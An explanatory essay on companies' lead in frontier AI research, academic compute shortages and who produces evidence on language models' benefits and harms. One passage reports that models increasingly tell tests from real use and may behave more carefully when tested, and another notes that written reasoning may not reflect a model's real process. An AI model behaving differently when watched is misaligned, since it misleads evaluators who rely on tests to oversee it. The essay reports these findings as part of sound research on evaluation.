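# Industry dominance of frontier AI research and the case for public investment in AI safety evidence

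## What is being claimed, and what counts as safety evidence?

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language, often with further training to follow instructions and use tools. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build almost all of them, and many researchers and officials have concluded from this that public money should go toward producing evidence about AI safety.

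The argument combines three claims: companies lead frontier AI research, universities and policymakers have fallen behind, and governments should therefore pay for research on the benefits and harms of large language models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025, supports much of the first two claims. According to the panel, a small number of private firms dominate frontier development, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand what is changing. The panel's mandate keeps it from prescribing policy, but it writes that closing the gaps requires sustained investment in states' own capacity.

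### What the case for funding assumes

Industry's lead in AI research does not by itself justify public spending. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which argues for more support for universities, concedes that society needs no public-minded counterweight where industry's goals align with society's. The case for public investment therefore also has to show that these interests diverge because companies have reason to avoid some questions about their models, or to answer them too favorably.

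A grant pays for salaries and computer time, but it does not give researchers access to a company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines rigorous outside verification as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that standard, even a well-funded team cannot do rigorous verification if the company refuses it access. People also disagree about who has the skill to do the work. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described a view among AI safety researchers, probably a prejudice, that much of the good work has not come from traditional academia. Others in the same study doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories and advise universities not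 to compete there. They want universities to judge the quality of research, check whether others can reproduce it and act as a counterweight to private interests. Funding this work would probably cost much less than funding a public frontier model.

Public funding is one of several ways to pay for safety evidence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that outside assessments are short of money and that philanthropy is too unpredictable to fill the gap, so it proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into. The case for public funding instead rests on spillovers, the standard rationale for research grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this rationale to AI safety.

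Public money must also produce independent research, in which the developer of the model being studied does not control the question, method or publication. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, says outside evaluations are legitimate because they are free of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. A government grant does not guarantee this independence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) urges governments to prioritise independent work, but also warns of a feedback loop in which researchers with industry money have an advantage when they apply for government money. A government that hopes to attract AI companies also has its own interests.

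Someone also has to use the findings while they are still relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Research eases this dilemma only if it is finished before the decision is made, and preferably before the model under study is obsolete.

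Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true, and the right remedy depends on which one is false. If the obstacle is access, a law requiring companies to admit researchers may achieve more than a grant. If companies could pay through a levy or a pooled fund, taxpayers may not have to. Public funding may still be justified, but the case has to be made separately for each question, and the size of industry's lead gives it little support.

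### How the argument arose

Until the early 2000s companies and universities had fairly even shares of AI research, according to Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Drug research still has a comparable balance. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies the shift in AI, told Eastwood that universities can identify new drug targets at reasonable cost while companies run the clinical trials. In AI the boundary between basic and applied work is much harder to find. Researchers at Google devised the Transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, in 2017, and as Brookings notes, this piece of basic research went into industry's models almost immediately. Universities had still produced the largest number of notable models each year until 2014, by the count in Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. (Notable models are those that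 the research group Epoch AI lists for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation.)

The warnings began with concern about access to compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the non-AI conferences to estimate how AI publishing would have developed without the rise of deep learning in 2012. Large technology firms and universities in the world's top 50 published far more AI papers than that estimate, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 published fewer. Ahmed and Wahed called this gap the "compute divide" and suggested that governments might have to provide a national research cloud. Their result doesn't fit the slogan that universities lag, because the elite ones gained along with the firms.

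ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the complaint to a wider public. In early 2023, Wald and King called on the U.S. government to invest in research tools for people outside the largest technology companies (*ChatGPT shows the U.S. government needs to step up on AI*). That October, a group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate called instead for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (Carrier Management, 2023).

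Two days later the British prime minister announced a government testing body. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said, more cautiously, that a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the leading companies. It added that companies' safety research had no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. The institute opened on 2 November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. The United States created its own the same month, and in May 2024 governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of such bodies, according to Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute*. Frazier argues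 in *Prioritizing International AI Research* that an international body would suit research on AI risks better than national ones.

Over those three years, the worry had shifted from who can take part in AI research to who can check it. People still conflate the two, but a government can fund a research cloud without funding a testing institute, and vice versa.

### What outsiders can see of a model

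How much a checker can learn about a model depends on the access the developer gives. With access through an application programming interface (API), a researcher sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's reply, but never sees the parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can run, inspect and modify it on their own machines. They do not necessarily get the training data, so some people reserve "open source" for models released with more of what was used to build them. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none", because others can retrain it for malicious purposes. The panel rates that ability highest for closed models, but still considers it insufficient.

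Developers also publish system cards, documents in which they report tests of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. A system card can contain much that no outsider could have found out, but the developer decides what goes into it.

### Four kinds of safety evidence

Safety evidence means findings, favorable or not, that bear on a model's benefits and harms and on how well its safeguards work. It comes from tests before release, studies of how models work internally, controlled trials with users, and monitoring after release. It is easy to rely on one of these methods for a question that only another can answer.

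In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company turns a frontier model into a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. (The setting is realistic, since the United Nations panel cites a finding that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness.) Before release, testers write 1,000 descriptions of patients, doctors agree on the right advice for each, and the chatbot gives that advice in 940 cases. A red team, people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, tries to get it to recommend a dangerous dose. The company can repeat both tests on each new version, and this testing catches many faults before they reach a patient.

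The score of 94% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the descriptions resemble published exam questions, the model may have memorised the answers during training. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so careful behaviour in a test may not carry over. If the testers wrote only in English, they learned little about how the model would respond to a patient who writes in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation in Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The written cases are also complete, whereas a frightened parent may type only half a sentence. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The UK government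 accepted this limit when it founded its institute, whose evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe".

Researchers can use interpretability research, which looks inside a model, to find out why the chatbot failed the other 60 cases. One method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. Another is to record the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, and train a small program called a classifier to predict from them whether, for instance, the model is being honest. Suppose the researchers find that the signal for the patient's age fades in long conversations, and that the failures cluster there. They can then expect the same fault in cases that no tester wrote, and the company can repair a cause instead of 60 separate mistakes.

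A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its advice, and would then mislead anyone who relied on it. Researchers can't see activations through an ordinary API, so they can study them in a closed model only if the company grants deeper access. Examining the network also can't show how many people will follow the advice or what happens to those who do.

Researchers need human participants for that. In a controlled trial, they might recruit 2,000 adults, randomly assign half to use the chatbot and half to use a search engine, and count how many in each group choose the right level of care. Bengio and colleagues use the term "uplift study" for a comparison of how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Suppose 62% of the chatbot group and 60% of the search group choose correctly. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in groups of 1,000. A chatbot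 that scored 94% on its own would then have made no detectable difference to the people using it, perhaps because they left out an important symptom or did not believe the answer. Testing the model by itself could not have revealed this. If the gap had been large, the researchers could have attributed it to the chatbot because they had assigned people to the groups at random.

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If the chatbot gives one user in 50,000 advice that ends in a death, a group of 1,000 users has about a 2% chance of including such a case. If none of the 1,000 die, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of participants) rules out only death rates above roughly 1 in 330. A rate just below that would still mean about 3,000 deaths per million users. Trials are also slow, and the company may have replaced the model before the results appear.

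After release, there are enough users to detect rare harms. Among five million users, a rate of one in 50,000 means 100 deaths. Monitoring can draw on anonymised usage data, incident reports and users' own accounts, and it also picks up unplanned uses, such as teenagers asking the medical chatbot for help with panic attacks. But monitoring has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 100 would have died anyway, or how many other users reached hospital in time because the chatbot sent them there. Conversation logs also don't record what happens after the user closes the window. That outcome is either in a hospital's records or not recorded at all.

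The company that runs a chatbot holds the logs of its use. According to the United Nations panel, developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and the maker of an open-weight model may be unable to see how it is used once people have downloaded it. Providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent incident databases. Both the reports and the databases depend on somebody noticing that a chatbot was involved.

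## How far ahead is industry, and why?

Companies built almost every prominent AI model of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, lists 95 notable models for that year. Industry built 87 of them, industry and universities built five together, other organisations built two, and a university working alone built one. OpenAI had the largest total with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. For 2024, Epoch AI had found no notable model from academia at all, as Allen and Taufer (2026) note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

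In published research, however, universities lead. They produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.4% from government institutions and 11.5% from companies, excluding publications with unknown author affiliations. Since a count of publications gives a minor conference paper the same weight as a discovery, Stanford HAI also sorts each year's 100 most-cited AI papers by sector. Universities had the most papers on that list every year from 2021 to 2024. Industry had 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024.

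I would be a mistake to read those six papers as the whole of industry's contribution.

Google is listed on seven of the top papers of 2024 and Microsoft on five. Much of the companies' work must therefore fall under collaborations with universities, which Stanford HAI counts separately. The 2024 papers are also still collecting citations, and citation patterns differ for company-funded papers.

Companies also keep more of their work to themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated that an all-company team was about 32 percentage points less likely to release its code than an all-university team. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models. Publication counts may therefore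 leave out a company's best work.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. A model qualifies under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* if it passes any one of several tests: more than 5,000 citations, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance, more than a million monthly users, or a high training cost. A training cost is high if it is over $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add a model they judge equally notable.

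The user and cost tests favour companies almost by definition. Few universities run a product with a million monthly users, and the cost test gets harder every time a company sets a new spending record. If the most expensive model cost $400 million to train, another model must cost at least $4 million to qualify. Epoch AI's search method probably tilts the list further. Its staff follow the news and the main AI companies' releases, so they add a famous model within days but may take months to add an obscure one. Epoch AI also warns that its projections cover only notable models, and that well below the frontier the total number of published models could easily be four times as high.

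Besiroglu and colleagues dropped wide use and prominent deployment as selection criteria because companies have ready access to customers. They kept models that were highly cited, historically important or state of the art. Among the quarter of these models that used the most compute for their time, the share built by university labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry therefore still leads when models aren't selected for popularity. Ranking models by compute still favours whoever owns the most chips, but that is reasonable when the question is who can build the largest models.

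The most important models for safety evidence are those at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Overview* defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This definition is much narrower than "notable", which can include a cheap model with an unusually high number of citations, and university models have almost no chance of meeting it. The publication figures, in which universities remain well ahead, instead measure who studies AI.

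### How the gap opened

In 2023, Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher who compared AI with drug development, and two colleagues gathered much of the early evidence of industry's lead. They tracked three inputs to AI research (skilled people, computing power and data) and then checked whether industry's dominance of these inputs was reflected in research results.

According to records from North American universities, 21% of new computer science PhDs who specialised in AI went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, far faster than the number of computer science faculty. There were no direct records of computing power to compare, so the number of parameters in image-recognition models was used as a stand-in. In 2021 industry's models were on average 29 times bigger than those from universities. The evidence on data is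 mostly examples. WhatsApp's users, for instance, were sending about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a university has no comparable source.

Industry's share of the results also grew. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies held the best score, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. At leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

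That 38% is more than three times the 11.5% in Stanford HAI's publication count, but both can be right. The 38% covers only leading conferences and includes any paper with at least one company author, while the 11.5% covers every kind of AI publication. Anyone who repeated the parameter-count comparison today would have to estimate compute another way. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while estimated training compute kept rising, and several leading companies no longer disclose parameter counts.

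Thompson and his colleagues also compared budgets. U.S. government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. Industry spent more than $340 billion worldwide. These figures probably overstate the research gap, because industry's total covers all AI spending, not just research. A narrower comparison still favours the companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $1.5 billion on one subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019, as much as the U.S. agencies allocated two years later.

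Besiroglu and colleagues measured the difference in hardware more directly, using what researchers reported in their 2021 NeurIPS papers. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. But the two groups overlapped a lot. Only about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, so most company researchers were working on a scale that some university could match. The gap was much wider for the largest models. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, was the largest language-style model from an academically led team at the time. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, yet it used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model.

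China was a partial exception, since a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry came from Chinese research organisations, some with generous government support. This suggests that industry's lead depends partly on how much governments spend.

### Are new PhDs still leaving for industry?

The shift of graduates into industry has partly reversed since 2022. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada using the Taulbee Survey, a yearly survey of computing departments.

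| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The shares in the table cover only graduates who took a job in one of the three sectors. Industry's share for 2024 drops to 62.75% when the total also includes people who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.

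Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022. The number who went into academia almost doubled, and that increase accounts for 66 of the 80 additional graduates. (The chapter's opening summary says industry's share was flat, but the number was flat and the share fell.) Stanford HAI concludes that the figures cast doubt on claims of a brain drain.

They do weaken it, but industry still hires twice as many new AI PhDs as academia, and its share in 2024 was only about five points below the level that alarmed people in 2020. A two-year change among a few hundred people could also reverse quickly. And the survey of graduates does not cover experienced staff, so a department that hires a new assistant professor and loses a senior one to a company would look better in this table than it is.

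The government column is the smallest, but it may matter most for public oversight. Nine new AI PhDs entered government in 2024 across two countries with a combined population of about 380 million.

### Why companies lead

The most obvious reason is the cost of training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. This figure spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, the largest expenses were specialised chips and staff, each of which cost tens of millions of dollars. Energy made up only 2% to 6% of the total.

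Costs have risen a good deal since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Before it begins, a company pays for smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. They also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A university that could pay for one frontier run would still lack the experiments that companies use to decide which run is worth paying for. A follower can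 learn some of this from the leaders' publications and products, so it may not have to repeat all of the spending, but Denain and Wu found the evidence for this effect inconclusive.

Companies get this money from investors and customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this pays for answering customers' questions rather than for research. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training models, as Epoch AI calculates from press reports. Even so, university budgets have grown far more slowly. Median research spending at U.S. computing departments that award PhDs rose about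 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, Allen and Taufer report. In the most recent year, the growth came from the richest departments, while spending at the poorest stayed nearly flat.

Training a large model takes skilled engineers as well as chips. They have to divide the work among thousands of chips, keep the chips exchanging results, and restart the run when some fail. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this is a discipline of its own and needs dedicated staff, whereas a PhD student usually works alone or in a small team. Several leading AI companies also sell cloud computing or partner with a company that does, which gives their researchers cheap access to data centres and the people who maintain them.

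Anthropic and OpenAI bring in enough revenue per employee to outbid universities for almost anyone they want, and they can also offer computing power that no university has. Epoch AI estimates that revenue per employee is about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. These figures don't measure profit, and both companies have spent heavily to earn that revenue.

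Private data is another advantage for industry, and it may be growing. Early language models were trained mostly on public web pages, which a university could also collect. As developers use up the best public text, they have started to buy access to other text. For example, Stanford HAI reports that the *New York Times* agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training. A university could in principle sign such a contract, but it would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

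Finally, a company with a popular product learns from its users. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet, rejects the first formula and accepts the second, the company has an example of a mistake and its correction on a real task. From millions of such exchanges, the company can see where the model fails and, if its privacy terms allow, use them to train or test the next version. A better version attracts more users, who bring in more revenue and more examples. A university can use a grant to buy chips and hire engineers, but it has no mass product from which to collect this feedback.

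Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and some of the gap may exist because academics choose other work. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied than industry's and often needs little compute. They found that academics' share of publications fell most in topics where compute mattered more. This could be because academics could not afford the work or because they found it dull. Surveys of what researchers have and what they want help distinguish these explanations.

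### What academics have to work with

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports on the access that language-processing researchers in companies and universities have to GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in training AI models. Of the 229 who gave the number of GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had access to about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. People at large companies had more than people at universities, but also more than people at small companies, so access is unequal within industry too.

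Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing equipment was available for a single project. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days at a time. Some respondents waited two or three days for their turn, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Resources ranged from four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer at one professor's college to 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, which universities in Switzerland were about to share.

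The sample is small, and the respondents found the survey through social media and word of mouth, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Still, the answers suggest that money is a constraint. Two-thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Canada's national research computing platform has had a similar shortage. Academic demand for GPUs rose 25-fold in about a decade, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Both sets of figures predate the latest expansion of shared facilities such as the US National AI Research Resource.

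### A university cluster against a frontier training run

Many universities have a shared cluster with "a few hundred" data-centre GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation. For a cluster of 300 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, the chips alone would cost about $5.7 million at the 2024 price of $19,000 each.

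The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. An A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ of these per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 35% of their maximum speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu use for this kind of training. The time needed is the total number of operations divided by the speed of the whole cluster:

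5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (300 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 490 years.

The same formula gives the time for other equipment. An H100 has a maximum speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Equipment | Time to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|
| 4 A100s (one academic's typical share) | about 36,500 years |
| 300 A100s (a university cluster) | about 490 years |
| 300 H100s (a newer university cluster) | about 150 years |
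| 10,000 H100s (the Swiss universities' shared chips) | about 4.6 years |
| 167,000 H100s | 100 days |

Universities would need longer than these times suggest, because the calculation assumes that nobody else uses the cluster, that no chip breaks and that the chips exchange data fast enough to work as one machine. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents could not combine several machines for one job. The largest training runs of 2026 have also probably used more compute than Grok 4's, since Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

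A university could try to rent the chips instead. The run would take about 400 million H100-hours, which would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion at Denain and Wu's price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the price of the 300 A100s.

Computing power differs even more between whole organisations than between single runs. By Stanford HAI's figures, the world had the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using at least a tenth of the world's AI computing power at that time, or about 1.7 million H100s. The 300 A100s are equivalent to about 94 H100s, so on this estimate OpenAI had roughly 18,000 times as much computing power.

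The same cluster is adequate for other work. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four A100s can train Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice as much GPU time. Most academics in the survey used their chips to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Much safety research is of this kind. A team testing whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice has to run the chatbot many times, which takes far less computing power than building one. Falling prices and open-weight models keep extending what such a team can do.

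The 490-year figure is a strong argument against asking a university to build a rival to Grok 4 on its own cluster, but whether a university can study Grok 4 depends more on what xAI lets outsiders see.

### Do universities still supply the ideas?

One objection is that universities produce the ideas and companies only scale them. Allen and Taufer argue something similar, that academics have often responded creatively to scarce resources and developed ideas that later scaled. If this is generally true, counting notable models gives companies credit for ideas that came from universities.

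University researchers have made several important advances in AI. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and trained it on two gaming GPUs. Google hired all three the next year. The Transformer came from Google, but it relies on attention, a technique that lets a model weigh the relevance of each word to every other. Researchers working in Montreal had introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. In 2022, a team based mainly at Stanford devised FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation so that a chip moves less data in and out of its slower memory. Developers across the industry have adopted it.

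Ideas now also move from industry to academia. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and a small academic field grew around it, with universities doing much of the analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers on BERT or related models in 2019 and 65 in 2021.

Good ideas can also make up for some of the missing compute. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, mainly by choosing its training data more carefully. Stanford HAI describes the two as comparable on several benchmarks, but this overstates Olmo's performance on at least one of them. In Stanford HAI's chart of results on a 2025 mathematics competition, the closely related Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%. That is still a strong result for a model of Olmo's size, and it suggests that a well-funded nonprofit can stay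 fairly close to the frontier without reaching it.

All of these examples benefit from hindsight. People remember AlexNet because it worked, but nobody keeps a list of the university ideas that failed when a company tried them at scale, or that no company tried. The citation figures are a better test because they cover the whole field, and they support the view that universities remain a major source of influential work.

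The objection is weaker for safety. FlashAttention was easy to prove on modest equipment because it gives the same answer as the older method, and anyone with a suitable chip can time the two. Claims about how a frontier model behaves are harder to check this way, because some abilities appear only in large models and some faults, such as toxic language, can get worse with size. A safeguard that works on a model with a billion parameters may therefore fail on one a thousand times larger, and a researcher who has only the small model cannot find out.

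## Who produces the evidence on language models' benefits and harms?

Universities probably produce most published AI safety research, but developers run the most extensive tests of frontier models before release and hold almost all the records of how people use those models afterwards. A count of papers is therefore a poor guide to who knows most about any one model.

### Which producers supply which evidence

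Most of the evidence from developers comes from tests they run before release and report in system cards. Stanford HAI looked for published results on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, and found that most were missing. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine. Yet almost all of these developers publish scores on the same standard tests of mathematics, science and coding. Stanford HAI points out that the companies do test for safety internally. But they rarely use a common set of tests, so their results are hard to compare, and a hospital choosing between two models may not be able to find out which is harder to misuse.

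Developers are also the main source of monitoring after release, because they have the logs. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Anthropic has also built Clio, a tool that summarises users' conversations while protecting their privacy. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not businesses that use the model through the API.

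Universities supply most of the controlled trials, since they can recruit participants and give them a chatbot without the developer's help. They also do much of the interpretability research, often on open-weight models. To monitor how people use chatbots, academics have to find conversations that users have made public. In a 2025 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 35,000 excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. They found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. People are more likely to post a disturbing conversation than a dull one, so the excerpts can't show how often these harms happen.

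Non-profit evaluators mostly supply tests. METR, for instance, measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help, and the consortium MLCommons runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Several frontier models received ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, according to Stanford HAI, but every model did worse when testers tried to bypass its safeguards.

Non-profits also help monitor harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors review each submission by hand, and their sources lean toward English-language media and prominent cases. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists looking for such stories.

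Government institutes also concentrate on testing. Stanford HAI lists fully operational ones in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. Some, including the UK's AI Security Institute, test models before release under agreements with the developers.

### How much AI research is about safety?

Estimates of the share of AI research that concerns safety run from about 2% to 16%, mainly because researchers count different papers and define safety differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own and applied it to AI research as a whole in *Still a drop in the bucket*. A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers three leading machine learning conferences.

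| Count | Papers covered | Method | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Trained classifier, very broad definition | About 2% |
| Stanford HAI | Four general AI conferences, 2025 | Keywords, including terms for fairness and privacy | About 8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model reads titles and abstracts, narrower definition | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
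| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Keywords, then a check by a language model | 12% for universities, 16% for companies |

People who want more safety research often quote the estimate that 2% of AI research, or about 45,000 articles, concerns safety. That is a share of all AI research, much of which has little to do with language models. Medical applications alone make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The 2% figure also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and unpublished company research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted in 2024 that ETO's parent centre has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that also funds AI safety research. A low figure suits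 a funder that considers the field neglected. But ETO used a very broad definition of safety research, which should have pushed the figure up.

Both conference counts put the current share at about 8%, but Stanford HAI reports that the share has been flat since 2019, whereas the narrower count shows a 25-fold increase. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Stanford HAI counts work on fairness, privacy and explainability, which was already common in 2019. The narrower count puts most of that work in other categories and keeps research on frontier models and on models that pursue unintended goals. Little such research existed in 2019. The narrower count's 2026 figure also covers only two of the three conferences, because the third had not yet taken place.

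The narrower count is probably the best of the four for showing who studies frontier models, since it is the most recent and its definition is closest to the subject. Its main weakness is that it covers only papers accepted at conferences, while a large part of safety research appears as preprints, reports or blog posts. The topics reflect this, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 on interpretability and only 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers and government institutes publish many such tests in documents that do not go through conference review.

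### How much of it comes from companies?

None of these counts divides the whole field's safety papers by sector, but two of them give a partial answer.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at six universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched an open database for terms such as "language model" and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a company with two of four authors got half a paper. By this count, the companies wrote the equivalent of 255 safety papers and the universities 438, so the companies produced 37% of their combined total.

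The companies' share in this sample is not an estimate of their share in the whole field. The sample contains five of the most active companies but only six universities, all American, and no non-profits or government institutes. Adding more universities would lower the companies' share.

The conference count suggests a much smaller share. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers counted, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper involved more than one of these companies, together they would appear on 232 of about 2,300 papers, or roughly 10%. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the count misses an estimated one in ten affiliations with the organisations it tracks. The count also gives no total for all companies.

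Most of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Among the listed philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

Companies have more influence than their share of papers suggests. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But citations measure attention, and a paper about a famous company's model attracts attention whether or not its methods are unusually good.

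### What company researchers study

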